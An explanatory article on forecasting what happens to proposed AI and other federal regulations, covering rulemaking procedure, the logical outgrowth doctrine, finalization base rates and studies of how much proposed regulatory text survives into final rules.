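# Forecasting how proposed AI regulations change before they are finalized

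## What can happen to a proposed rule before it becomes final?

A proposed rule is a draft regulation that a government agency publishes for public comment. After considering the comments, the agency may adopt a final rule, which is binding. The final rule often differs from the proposal, and some proposals are never finalized. Businesses that would have to comply with a rule, and groups that want it stricter or dropped, therefore try to predict the outcome early. For artificial intelligence (AI), this includes predicting what will happen to legislation, because many AI requirements start as bills in US state legislatures or as draft European Union (EU) laws. The procedure determines who can change the text, when, and by how much.

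### Notice and comment in the United States

A US federal rule starts with a statute in which Congress sets a goal and leaves details to an agency. The agency's regulations can then bind people just as a statute does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), precise instructions from Congress leave the agency less discretion. Clauses that only restate the statute are therefore unlikely to change. For everything else, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure, called notice and comment.

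An agency first drafts a notice of proposed rulemaking, which must cite its legal authority and give either the terms of the rule or a description of the issues. If the rule is "significant", the agency must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, before publishing it. According to Harvard EELP's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025), a rule is significant if it would affect the economy by at least $100 million, interfere with another agency's work, change entitlements, grants or loan programs, or raise "novel legal or policy issues". An AI rule could easily qualify on the last ground even if it cost little. OIRA examines the cost-benefit analysis, compares the draft with the president's policy and collects objections from other agencies, generally within 90 days.

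Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were exempt from this review until President Trump's executive order in the Federal Register (2025) extended it to them in February of that year. Outsiders cannot read a draft during the review, but the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists each draft's stage, the date it arrived and any legal deadline.

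After the review, the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 90 days. Courts require the agency to answer "significant" comments, which one appeals court has described as those that raise relevant points and would require a change in the rule if accepted. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused an air-pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a significant concern. Harvard EELP's reading is that commenters had not raised that concern specifically, so the ruling may have raised the standard agencies must meet. An agency can still meet its duty by explaining why it rejects a comment, without changing the rule.

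The agency then revises its text and, if the rule is significant, sends it back to OIRA for a second review of up to 90 days. Once the final rule appears in the Federal Register, at least 30 days must normally pass before it takes effect, or 60 for a "major" rule, which mostly means one with an annual effect of $100 million or more. If both reviews take the full 90 days and the comment period lasts 60, those steps and the 30-day wait take nine months, not counting the time staff spend writing the rule and reading the comments.

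Even after an agency publishes a final rule, Congress can overturn it by a joint resolution that the president signs, which also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and a court may vacate (cancel) it if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. Forecasters who predict that a rule will be "final by June" should therefore specify whether they mean that it will be published, take effect or survive in court by then.

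Some rules skip the proposal, so there is no proposed text to compare with the binding one. If an agency shows "good cause," such as an emergency, it can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterwards. It can also issue a direct final rule, which takes effect unless somebody objects. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, cite a Union of Concerned Scientists count that about 31 percent of final rules from January 20 to July 31, 2025 skipped notice and comment. They also cite an estimate that agencies never issued a definitive version of about 60 percent of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s.

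In AI policy, agencies also often publish requests for information, which ask for views without proposing anything binding. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, assembled 40 federal AI dockets (the public files that collect comments) from ten agencies. They counted requests for information alongside proposed regulations, and the government responses they looked for included guidance documents, white papers and reports. The notice-and-comment procedure is the same for an AI rule as for a railroad rule, but a forecaster first has to check that the agency has proposed a rule.

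### How far the final text may move

An agency may change a proposed rule before making it final, but courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, a term that first appeared in a 1974 appeals court decision. This requirement lets the agency act on comments without starting over, while still letting people know what to comment on. The Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum* (2024) summarizes the test as whether interested parties "should have anticipated" the change and so had reason to comment on it. A change fails if a new round of comment would give them their first chance to raise criticisms that the agency might find convincing.

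Courts can uphold a large change to a proposed rule and reject a small one, depending on whether the agency gave notice that it might make the change. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed to limit lead in workplace air to 100 micrograms per cubic meter and then adopted a limit of 50. A federal appeals court upheld the stricter limit in 1980 because the agency had asked in its notice whether 100 left an appropriate margin of safety. One judge dissented, noting that nobody had submitted evidence on whether industry could afford to meet 50. In 2013 the same court rejected a much smaller change. The Environmental Protection Agency had replaced "will be required" with "is required" in a test for emissions penalties, which determined whether the test was forward-looking or backward-looking. The agency had given no hint that it might revise that clause.

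A final rule can also change something that the proposal gave no sign of changing. The Department of Agriculture once proposed changes to a food program for women and young children, named the foods whose sugar content it considered a concern, and left flavored milk on the approved list. After reading the comments, it removed flavored milk. A court held in 1985 that chocolate makers had no reason to think from the proposal that flavored milk was at issue.

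Dropping part of a proposal is usually legally safer than adding to it. When railroads complained in 1994 that a safety agency had adopted only part of its proposal, the court answered that it took "no great leap of logic or imagination" to foresee partial adoption, or no rule at all. But courts can reject a withdrawal that also imposes a new policy. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) recounts an example. The railroad agency proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016. In 2019 it withdrew the proposal and declared in the same document that states could not set their own minimums. Another appeals court struck down the withdrawal in 2021. In its view, the agency had in effect made a national one-person rule, which nobody could have anticipated from a proposal to require two. An agency that abandoned an AI rule and tried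 in the same document to block state AI rules would invite the same objection.

Agencies still lose in court over final rules that differ too much from what they proposed. In *State of Iowa v. Chris Wright*, a federal appeals court vacated an Energy Department rule on how to rate the fuel economy of electric vehicles. The department had violated notice-and-comment procedures, and its final rule included a calculation method that it had never proposed. The court also found that another part of the rule exceeded the department's authority. An agency that wants to make a large change can protect itself by publishing a supplemental notice and taking comments again, though this delays the final rule.

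Because of the doctrine, forecasters can use the notice itself as evidence of how a rule might change. The alternatives an agency lists and the questions it asks the public indicate most of the changes it can safely make. A broader final rule is much more plausible if the agency asked about broadening it.

### State bills and EU laws

A US state bill is less tied to its original text than a proposed federal rule. After a legislator introduces it, a committee may amend it, send it on or never bring it to a vote. Both chambers must then pass the same text (Nebraska has only one chamber), after which the governor can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, which in most states takes more than a simple majority. They may rewrite a bill almost completely, within whatever limits the state constitution places on its subject, and they don't have to answer objections in writing. Bills also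 face stricter deadlines than federal rules. A bill fails if it has not passed by the end of the session, or in some states by the end of the second year's session, so big changes can come in the last days before a deadline. Legislatures publish the successive versions, so an outsider can follow a bill's changes as they happen, which is impossible while an agency revises a rule internally.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes a law, and both the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states sit, must agree on it. In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts its report and speaks for Parliament on the proposal, as the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* explains. The Council works out its own position, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet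 with the Commission in informal sessions called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must each formally approve the compromise. The first reading has no time limit, but at second reading each institution has three months, which it can extend by one. According to the Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85 percent of laws pass at the end of the first reading or the beginning of the second. That figure excludes proposals that fail because the Commission withdraws them or because Parliament and the Council never agree.

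### The outcomes to forecast

Five outcomes cover what can happen under all three procedures:

- Final largely as proposed: the parties covered, their duties, the thresholds and the enforcement stay about where they were, whatever happens to the wording.
- Narrowed: the final text covers fewer parties, imposes fewer or weaker duties, sets higher thresholds or weakens enforcement.
- Broadened: the final text covers more parties, adds or strengthens duties, lowers thresholds or toughens enforcement.
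- Delayed: the text is still pending after the date its authors announced, or it passes with later compliance dates than they proposed.
- Withdrawn or lapsed: the authors formally cancel the proposal, or leave it to die without an announcement.

A lapse is the hardest of these to observe. Federal agencies list their planned rules in a government-wide calendar, the Unified Agenda. Dobkin (2026), in *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, counted 1,437 actions at the proposed stage, 985 at the final stage, 808 in the "long-term" category and 628 "completed". These labels can mislead because "completed" includes withdrawn rules and the proposed stage includes notices that agencies have not yet published, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2024). "Long-term" means that the agency expects no action within twelve months.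 The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also keeps a list of "inactive" rules, which agencies have set aside for more review while keeping the title and identification number for possible future use. A rule can stay on that list for years without being cancelled.

The outcomes can also overlap, as they did for the train-crew rule. After a court struck down the withdrawal, the agency proposed a new version in 2022 and finalized it in April 2024. A forecaster in 2016 could therefore have correctly predicted either that the proposal would be withdrawn, as it was in 2019, or that there would be a two-person rule within ten years. The final rule was also looser than the 2022 proposal in one respect and stricter in another. As the Eleventh Circuit describes it, the proposal banned one-person crews on trains with hazardous materials, while the final rule allows them in some cases. But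 a railroad that needs special approval must now show that one person is "as safe or safer" than two, where the proposal had required only consistency with railroad safety. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule in August 2026.

Suppose an agency proposes a rule requiring employers to test for bias in any AI system they use to screen job applicants. In its notice, the agency asks whether the rule should also cover systems that rank staff for promotion.

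| Clause | Proposed | Final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 50 or more staff | 250 or more staff | Narrowed |
| Decisions covered | Hiring | Hiring and promotion | Broadened |
| Bias test | Every year | Every year | None |
| Start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Delayed |

Suppose the higher threshold cuts the number of employers from 40,000 to 8,000, but these large employers make 70 million of the 100 million hiring decisions covered by the proposal. Covering promotions adds 45 million decisions. The final rule then applies to 80 percent fewer employers but 15 percent more decisions, 115 million in all. "Will the rule be narrowed?" has no single answer because it doesn't specify whether to count employers or decisions. A question with a single answer is "Will the final rule, if the agency publishes it by the end of 2027, apply to employers with fewer than 100 staff?"

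### Base rates and reference classes

Once the question is clear, a forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases. Choosing that set of past cases, called the reference class, takes judgment. In an invented example, 140 of 200 past proposals from all agencies became final within three years, a base rate of 70 percent. Of the 20 proposals that concerned new technology, 9 became final, or 45 percent. Of the 4 technology proposals that came out in the last year before a change of president, 1 became final, or 25 percent.

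If the new proposal concerns AI and an election is a year away, the group of four resembles it most but is also the least reliable guide. If one more of the four had become final, the rate would have risen from 25 to 50 percent, while one more among the 200 would have raised the rate by only half a percentage point. A sensible estimate falls somewhere between the three rates, and how close it is to those of the smaller groups depends on how strongly the forecaster believes that technology and elections make a difference. Few federal AI rules have gone through the whole process, so forecasters have to rely on larger classes of rules on other subjects.

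The chance that a rule is narrowed depends on whether the denominator includes proposals that were not finalized. Suppose the agencies narrowed 60 of the 140 rules that became final within three years. The chance that a final rule is narrower than its proposal is then 60 in 140, or 43 percent. The chance that a new proposal becomes a narrowed final rule within three years is 60 in 200, or 30 percent, because the denominator also includes the 60 proposals that were not finalized in that time.

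## How often do proposed US rules become final, and how long does it take?

Measuring how often proposals become final requires finding out what happened to each one, including those the agency dropped without an announcement. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) did this for the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land, national parks and wildlife. The paper tested a common claim among legal scholars that rulemaking had "ossified" since the mid-1970s, meaning that demands from the courts, Congress and the White House had made it so slow and costly that agencies were abandoning useful rules. If the claim were right, Interior should have finalized a smaller share of its proposals after 1975 than before, and taken longer to finalize them.

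### Matching proposals to final rules

Yackee and Yackee searched the Federal Register for every proposal from 1950 to 1990 in which an Interior agency asked for comments on a change to its regulations, and found 2,792. For each, they looked for a final rule that cited the proposal's page number or publication date. If they found none, they searched by title and subject. They or their assistants then read each final rule to confirm the match. The work took more than a year. They searched for final rules through 2008, so even the newest proposals had 18 years to become final.

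Yackee and Yackee counted a proposal as a failure if they could find no final rule or if they found evidence that the agency had formally withdrawn it. Agencies often give up on a proposal without announcing it, so counting only formal withdrawals would miss many failures. When an agency revised a proposal and published it again, Yackee and Yackee usually treated the two versions as one attempt and matched the final rule to the original, so a rule they counted as a success can be quite different from what the agency first proposed.

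By this measure, Interior finalized nearly 89 percent of its proposals up to 1975 and nearly 88 percent afterwards. Rates varied more among its main agencies. The Fish and Wildlife Service finalized over 90 percent in both periods, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs fell from 89 to 78 percent. Roughly four points of that eleven-point fall came from six related proposals that the bureau published on one day in September 1982 and never finalized. They had a large effect because the bureau was publishing only about eleven proposals a year. Proposals in one package tend to fail together, so a forecaster should not treat them as independent cases.

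### How long the successful proposals took

Interior took much longer to finalize rules after 1975, while the share of its proposals that became final changed far less. In the earlier period, about 80 percent of the proposals that became final did so within 200 days, and about 90 percent within a year. After 1975, about 40 percent did so within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and it took roughly two years to reach 90 percent. Only 17 final rules in the whole dataset, less than 1 percent, took five years or more.

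Yackee and Yackee presented these timings as survival curves. In the Interior study, the curve shows the share of proposals still waiting to become final as time passes. After 1975, that share was about 60 percent at 200 days, 35 percent at one year and 10 percent at two years.

These curves leave out withdrawn proposals. Yackee and Yackee excluded them because agencies don't reliably report when they withdraw a proposal. With reliable dates, they could have kept each proposal in the data until it was withdrawn, as medical researchers normally do with patients who quit a trial. That would not have fully solved the problem, because the method assumes that patients who quit had the same prospects as those who stayed, and a proposal that an agency has just withdrawn has almost no chance of becoming final.

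The curves therefore describe only the proposals that became final. The 65 percent figure overstates the chance that a new proposal will become final within a year, because it excludes the 12 percent that never became final.

### The chances of a rule that is still pending

Combining the success rate with the timings gives a better estimate. Suppose agencies publish 1,000 proposals, and 880 eventually become final, following Interior's timings after 1975. Within a year, 65 percent of those 880, or 572, would be final, so a new proposal has about a 57 percent chance of being finished by then. Within two years, 792 would be final, or 79 percent of all proposals.

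The longer a proposal has been pending, the less likely it is to become final, because proposals that become final leave the pending group and those that never will make up a growing share of it. After one year, 428 of the 1,000 proposals are still pending, of which 308 will become final later (880 minus 572) and 120 never will. A proposal still pending at that point therefore has about a 72 percent chance of becoming final (308 in 428). After two years, 88 of the pending proposals will become final and the same 120 will not, so the chance is about 42 percent (88 in 208).

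In general, if *s* is the share of proposals that ever become final, and *f* is the share of those successes that are complete by a given date, then

chance that a pending proposal ever becomes final = *s*(1 − *f*) / [*s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)].

This formula assumes that agencies have not announced any of the failures, so an abandoned proposal looks the same as a slow one. If they had formally withdrawn 60 of the 120 failures by the end of the first year, only 368 proposals would still be pending, and each would have a 308 in 368, or 84 percent, chance of becoming final. With the same 60 withdrawals, the chance after two years would be 59 percent instead of 42. It therefore helps to know whether an agency usually announces its withdrawals, because if it does, a pending rule with no such announcement is more likely to become final.

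Most forecasting questions also have a deadline. Of the 428 proposals still pending after one year, 220 become final during the second year, so the chance of becoming final in the next twelve months is about 51 percent, well below the 72 percent chance of ever becoming final.

### Newer success rates

Studies of more recent rules from many agencies have mostly found lower finalization rates than Interior's. In *Writing the Rules of the Game*, Potter (2014) found that nearly three quarters of more than 4,000 proposals from 2000 to 2010 became final. For a later book, she collected more than 11,000 proposals from 1995 to 2014. Agencies eventually finalized about 84 percent of them, according to *Bending Rules*, the Cato Institute's review of the book. The two periods overlap, so the gap of about ten points is probably partly due to which rules she included and how long she followed them.

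*Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* (Liu 2024) links rulemakings from 1999 to 2023 to the careers of the officials who led them. Officials who had never worked outside the civil service could expect a little over 70 percent of their proposed rules to become final, compared with 80 to 90 percent for those with the most outside experience. Liu warns that this relationship may not be causal, since agencies may assign harder rules to some officials than to others. For forecasters, the result is mainly useful as further evidence that the typical rate is between 70 and 90 percent.

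The table below shows how much the choice within that range matters. Every row uses Interior's timings after 1975 and assumes that agencies have announced no failures.

| Share that ever become final | Final within one year | Final within two years | Ever final, if pending after one year | Ever final, if pending after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (Interior, 1976–1990) | 57% | 79% | 72% | 42% |
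| 84% (Potter's book, 1995–2014) | 55% | 76% | 65% | 34% |
| 75% (Potter's dissertation, 2000–2010) | 49% | 68% | 51% | 23% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom lowers the chance that a proposal will be finalized within a year by only 8 percentage points, but it nearly halves the chance that a proposal already pending for two years will be finalized. An error in the base rate therefore distorts forecasts about old proposals the most.

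### What the Unified Agenda includes and leaves out

Much of the recent research relies on the Unified Agenda, the calendar of planned rules that agencies are supposed to update every spring and fall. A rulemaking keeps the same identification number in every edition, so researchers can follow it from its first listing to its end.

A single edition of the Unified Agenda is not enough to calculate a success rate. The spring 2025 edition had 3,816 entries, of which 2,098 were active, 807 were long-term and 911 had been completed since the previous edition, according to Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Unified Agenda of regulatory actions*. The completed entries were 24 percent of the total, but they include withdrawals, and most of the other entries have not yet had the chance to succeed or fail. Many of the 911 were also removals of old rules, extensions of compliance dates or administrative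 updates.

In GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Biden's Fall 2023 Unified Agenda*, 42 of the 431 completed actions were in the class of rules with the largest economic effects, which at the time meant $200 million or more a year. Like the total, the 42 include both final rules and withdrawals, so they don't show how many of these rules became final.

To calculate a usable finalization rate, a researcher needs a fixed group of proposals. For example, they could list every rule an agency proposed in 2018, follow the rules' identification numbers through later editions of the Unified Agenda, and count separately how many became final, were withdrawn, are still pending, or no longer appear. They would then check the Federal Register to see whether any of the missing rules became final.

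Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2025), in *Personnel is Policy*, used the Agenda to follow 35,657 rules between 1997 and 2023. In an average month, agencies finalized 2.97 percent of the rules in progress and withdrew 0.86 percent, so about 78 percent of the recorded endings were final rules and 22 percent were withdrawals. The 78 percent figure is close to Potter's lower figure, but it is too low for published proposals alone. Bellodi and colleagues tracked rules from their first appearance in the Agenda, so their withdrawals include rules that agencies dropped before publishing a proposal.

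Leaving out proposals that agencies silently abandon makes the completion rate look higher than it is. Suppose an agency publishes 1,000 proposals, finalizes 750, formally withdraws 100 and drops the other 150 without announcing it. Comparing only final rules with announced withdrawals gives a rate of 750 out of 850, or 88 percent, but the true rate is 75 percent. Yackee and Yackee avoided this error by treating a missing final rule as a failure.

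Agencies rarely list even formal withdrawals in the Federal Register, according to Public Citizen's *Regulations Stopped by the Trump Administration Would Have Provided Crucial Public Protections*, so the public may not learn of them until the next Agenda comes out. Until then, a withdrawn rule looks the same as a delayed one. The wait can be long, as when the Obama administration skipped the spring 2012 edition or when the spring 2025 edition did not appear until September.

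The Agenda is also incomplete. Agencies decide what to list, and as the Competitive Enterprise Institute notes, they may leave out highly controversial plans. The withdrawal rate also varies over time. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2007) found that some agencies withdrew more proposals after control of Congress changed hands than after a new president took office.

### A dataset that cannot supply the rate

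*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. These totals can't update the figures above on their own, because they don't show how many of the proposals became final. The final rules equal 130 percent of the proposed rules, since some final rules never had a proposal and others follow proposals from before 2016. The agencies also had not had time to finish the newest proposals.

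Counting only the dockets that contain both a proposal and a final rule would remove part of the problem. However, Spangher and colleagues report 16,632 such dockets where they describe the dataset and 6,954 where they compare the text of proposals with that of final rules. Out of 17,198 proposals, the first count would mean that 97 percent became final and the second that 40 percent did. Neither count is a sound basis for estimating a finalization rate. The dataset is much better suited to studying how the text of a rule changes.

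### Do important rules take longer?

Interior's timings come from rules of every size, but an AI rule is likely to be "significant" in the legal sense. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* covers about 360 significant rules that became final. The median time from the notice of proposed rulemaking to the final rule was 401 days, compared with roughly 270 days at Interior after 1975, judging by the points on Interior's curve. About 46 percent of the significant rules took less than a year, compared with 65 percent at Interior. The slowest significant rules also took much longer than Interior's, with six taking more than ten years and another 34 taking more than five.

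Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found still longer times. It estimated that economically significant rules take about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). These figures are averages, which a few very slow rules raise more than they would a median. Public Citizen also started counting when a rule first appeared in the Agenda, which can be long before the agency publishes a proposal. Its estimate suits forecasts for newly announced rules but would be too pessimistic for a rule that has already reached the comment stage.

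Rules took over four years on average to become final when the agency had first published an advance notice, which asks for views before the agency drafts a proposal. Legal Planet points out that the notice may itself cause delay, or may be a sign that the rule is complicated or contentious. Under either explanation, a forecaster can treat an advance notice as a sign that the rule will take longer.

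Yackee and Yackee, however, had earlier studied rules from across the government between 1983 and 2006 and found that economically significant ones were not more likely to be delayed. This could be consistent with Public Citizen's figure if much of the extra time on important rules passes before the proposal appears. The difference between Cato's timings and Interior's could also come from the agencies and years involved rather than the importance of the rules.

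### Why Interior is a poor guide to AI rules

The Fish and Wildlife Service raised the Interior Department's average success rate from 1976 to 1990. It published about 45 percent of the department's proposals and had the highest success rate of the four main agencies. By the late 1980s, most of its rules concerned endangered species. Deciding whether to protect a species can be controversial, but the agency had done it many times. Congress had specified what it had to decide and, in many cases, had given it a year after the proposal to finalize or withdraw the rule. An agency writing its first AI rule has no such routine and may be working from a statute that doesn't mention AI.

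Even within this one agency, speed varied widely by subject. The Fish and Wildlife Service completed a little under 60 percent of its successful endangered species rules within one year and about 85 percent within two. It completed virtually all of its other successful rules within a year. Yackee and Yackee suggest that political controversy or the need to gather complex scientific evidence may explain the gap. Both are likely to affect AI rules.

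Yackee and Yackee had too many rules to sort them by importance. They acknowledge that their findings might not hold for agencies that write more technical or more consequential rules, although they doubt it. They also point out that agencies may never propose controversial rules they expect to fail, which would keep the success rate high. An AI proposal that an agency does publish has already passed some internal tests, and usually a White House review, so it has a better chance of becoming final than AI ideas in general. But a high success rate among published rules is little help in judging an idea that is still at the stage of a request for information.

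The pooled figures also provide little information about particular technology regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC is one of the five independent agencies with the most entries in the Agenda, so a forecaster could calculate its rate by following its past proposals individually. That rate would still mix AI rules with routine telecommunications rules, but it would be a closer match for AI regulation than wildlife rules are.

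Without such a count, a reasonable starting point for a contested AI proposal is Potter's lower success rate of 75 percent combined with Cato's timings for significant rules. Of 1,000 such proposals, 750 would eventually become final, 347 of them within the first year. A new proposal would have about a 35 percent chance of becoming final within a year, compared with 57 percent on Interior's record. Of the 653 proposals still pending after that year, 403, or 62 percent, would eventually become final. With the same 75 percent success rate but Interior's faster timings, that chance would be 51 percent. A year without a final rule is weaker evidence that the agency has given up when rules usually take longer to finish.

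## How much of a proposed rule's text survives?

An agency can finalize most of its proposed rules and still change much of their text. One way to measure the change is to count obligations, which are single instructions about what someone must, must not or may do. One rule can contain hundreds. The Interior Department has finalized most of its proposals, but in a recent count only 19 percent of its proposed obligations were still recognizable in its final rules. Two large studies from 2026 tracked obligations across many agencies. One found that about 32 percent survived into final rules, and the other found 57 percent.

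### Matching obligations by their wording

In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey analyzed federal rules published between 2016 and 2026. His software uses fixed grammatical rules to find obligations and split each one into an actor, a modal verb, an action and an object. For example, it splits "the operator must inspect the equipment" into "the operator", "must", "inspect" and "the equipment". Leahey used docket numbers and similar data to pair 954 proposals with their final rules. The software then searched each final rule for obligations structured like the proposed ones.

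About 13,700 proposed obligations had no match in the final rules, and the software classed about 2,050 others as matched but modified. The final rules contained about 6,700 obligations with no match in the proposals. Leahey concludes that notice and comment works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing, because removals outnumbered modifications by more than six to one.

Leahey describes the 32 percent both as obligations that survived "unchanged" and as obligations that survived in recognizable form, which would include modified ones. If the 32 percent includes modified obligations, his counts imply roughly 20,100 proposed obligations, of which 22 percent survived unchanged. If it excludes them, the total is roughly 23,200, and 41 percent survived in some form. The first reading is more likely, because he writes that agencies either removed the remaining obligations or rewrote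 them too heavily for the software to match.

The Treasury Department kept about 57 percent of its proposed obligations, three times Interior's share. Leahey can't explain the difference from his data, but he suggests that subjects may differ in technical complexity, outside involvement and political visibility, and that some agencies may revise more before they publish a proposal. AI rules tend to be technical and politically visible. If those features lower survival, AI proposals should keep less of their text than average.

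### Matching obligations by their meaning

Spangher and colleagues used language models to build DOCKET. They started from Leahey's idea of an obligation and had a model extract every obligation, permission, prohibition, condition and exception from the binding text of each rule, including requirements without a modal verb. They then gave the model two numbered lists for each docket, one of proposed provisions and one of final provisions, and had it label each provision as the same, modified, removed or added. They instructed it to ignore minor rewording and renumbering, and to label uncertain cases "modified".

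In the 6,954 dockets where the proposed and final texts could be compared, agencies kept 80,246 provisions, modified 12,466, deleted 70,279 and added 71,857. The 57 percent survival rate counts both kept and modified provisions; kept provisions alone were 49 percent of those proposed.

| | Leahey | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | 954 pairs of rules | 6,954 dockets |
| Basis for a match | Grammatical structure | Meaning |
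| Unchanged | 22% (or 32%) | 49% |
| Unchanged or modified | 32% (or 41%) | 57% |
| No match in the final rule | 68% (or 59%) | 43% |
| Change in total number of obligations | Down 35% (or 30%) | Up 1% |

The figures in brackets apply if Leahey's 32 percent excludes modified obligations. Even then, DOCKET's survival rate is 16 percentage points higher, so his ambiguous wording explains only part of the gap.

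### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious cause is that a rewording can count as a deletion. One proposal in DOCKET, from the Army Corps of Engineers, would close part of the Eagle River in Alaska to anyone without the enforcing agency's authorization. It says, "No persons, watercraft, or vessels shall enter, or remain, in the area," and then makes the exception. If the final rule had instead read, "People and vessels must have the agency's authorization to enter or remain in the area," the original sentence could count as deleted even though the restriction was essentially the same.

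| Part | Proposed clause | Reworded clause |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Persons, watercraft, vessels | People and vessels |
| Modal verb | Shall not | Must |
| Action | Enter or remain | Have |
| Object | The area | Authorization |

The provision would still require the same people and boats to stay out, but three of its four parts have changed. Software that compares structure would probably count one obligation as deleted and another as added, while a model that compares meaning should label the provision "same".

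Leahey acknowledges that his method measures whether the structure persists, and that an agency can rewrite an obligation while preserving it. He adds that the method can still match text after a good deal of editing, and that a heavy rewrite may have legal consequences even if the agency intended none, because courts read regulations closely. Both points are fair, but 68 percent is still not a good estimate of the share of duties that agencies drop.

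Matching by meaning can also overcount deletions. The Eagle River proposal bans entry and states in a separate sentence that the area is permanently closed to the public. If the Corps had merged the two, DOCKET's model could have matched only one of them to the merged version, because its instructions required one-to-one pairs, and the other would have counted as deleted. Similarly, when an agency splits a long provision in two, one half counts as new.

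Spangher and colleagues knew their model often missed provisions that an agency had moved or restructured. They had a stronger model review the results, and it joined 1,966 pairs of "removed" and "added" provisions that were the same provision. It also separated 1,770 pairs that did not belong together. They report that a second review changed the label on about 20 percent of pairs. A person checked only ten of the pairings and agreed with all ten, which would happen about 11 percent of the time even if a fifth of all pairings were wrong.

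Another reason for doubt is that supposedly new provisions make up 44 percent of all final provisions in DOCKET and between 41 and 51 percent in Leahey's data. Under the logical outgrowth test, agencies would be taking a great legal risk if nearly half of their final text were both new and unforeseeable. Many of the additions are probably reworded provisions or changes that the agency had raised in its notice.

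*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), a smaller study, points to the same weakness. It compared proposed and final obligations from 29 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings, using text similarity with a low threshold for a match. About 48 percent of the proposed obligations were unchanged, almost the same as in DOCKET, but fewer than 2 percent counted as dropped, compared with 43 percent in DOCKET. The low threshold probably hides some real deletions, and the study's own audit found text similarity unreliable for telling editorial changes from substantive ones. Still, the contrast suggests that the share of obligations counted as deleted depends heavily on how similar two sentences must be to count as versions of the same obligation.

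The mix of agencies could matter just as much. The EPA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) account for 60 percent of the proposed rules in DOCKET. Many FAA rules are routine orders to inspect or repair a particular aircraft model, and these have little reason to change after the proposal. Leahey does not report how his 954 pairs divide among agencies. In his data, Treasury and Interior differ by 38 points, which is more than the 25-point gap between the two studies' overall rates, so a different mix of agencies could explain the whole gap without any difference in matching.

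Errors in pairing documents would also lower measured survival. If software pairs a proposal with the wrong final rule, nearly every proposed obligation appears to have been dropped and nearly every final one appears new. Pairing is hard when one docket holds several rulemakings, and Leahey's 954 pairs are a small part of a decade's rules. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026), a monthly Notice & Comment column in which Leahey reports from the same database, found only seven pairs for April 2026, a month with 253 final rules. In those seven, agencies added 176 obligations and removed 21, the reverse of the pattern in his full dataset, so a handful of large rules can reverse the result for a month.

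Running both methods on the same pairs of rules would show how much of the gap comes from matching and how much from the choice of rules. Until then, neither survival rate is clearly better for a forecaster who cares about exact wording. DOCKET's rate is more relevant to a forecaster who cares about meaning, though the true figure may be higher. If a quarter of the provisions it counts as deleted survived in another form, the rate would rise from 57 to 68 percent.

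### Do final rules end up weaker or stronger?

A company that would have to comply with an AI rule usually cares more about whether the rule gets narrower than about how much of its text survives. Survival counts are weak evidence of narrowing. In Leahey's data, final rules contain about a third fewer obligations than their proposals, while in DOCKET they contain slightly more. Even if the two results matched, the number of provisions would be a poor measure of strictness, because DOCKET counts each exception as a provision. An agency that exempted small companies from an AI rule would add a provision while narrowing the rule.

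Leahey found that only about 0.6 percent of surviving obligations changed their force, for example from "must" to "may". This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. An obligation counts as surviving only if it keeps much of its structure, so the software is likely to miss obligations that an agency weakened by rewriting them. An agency can also weaken a duty without changing the verb. "Employers must test the system every year" and "employers must test the system every three years" have the same force by this measure, but the second requires a third as many tests.

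DOCKET comes closer to measuring direction. A model sorted the modified provisions into 14 types of change, including tighter or looser thresholds, added or removed exceptions, longer or shorter deadlines, and stronger or weaker enforcement. Spangher and colleagues do not report totals for these directions, but they found that 39 percent of the modified provisions had only cosmetic changes or clarified definitions. Another 24 percent were mismatches, meaning that the two texts concerned different obligations. The remaining 37 percent or so, roughly 3 percent of all proposed provisions, had some other change.

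Even these labels are uncertain. In a second review of 5,457 changes it had labeled cosmetic, the model relabeled 1,972 (36 percent) as substantive. A full count of tighter and looser changes would still omit most of what agencies did, because modified provisions make up only 8 percent of the modifications, deletions and additions in DOCKET.

Research on public comments also suggests that much of the editing is clarification. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that comments asking an agency only to clarify its language led to changes more than half the time, while requests for substantive changes succeeded much less often. A final rule can therefore have many edited sentences but nearly the same requirements. An agency can also exempt most of an industry by changing a single number.

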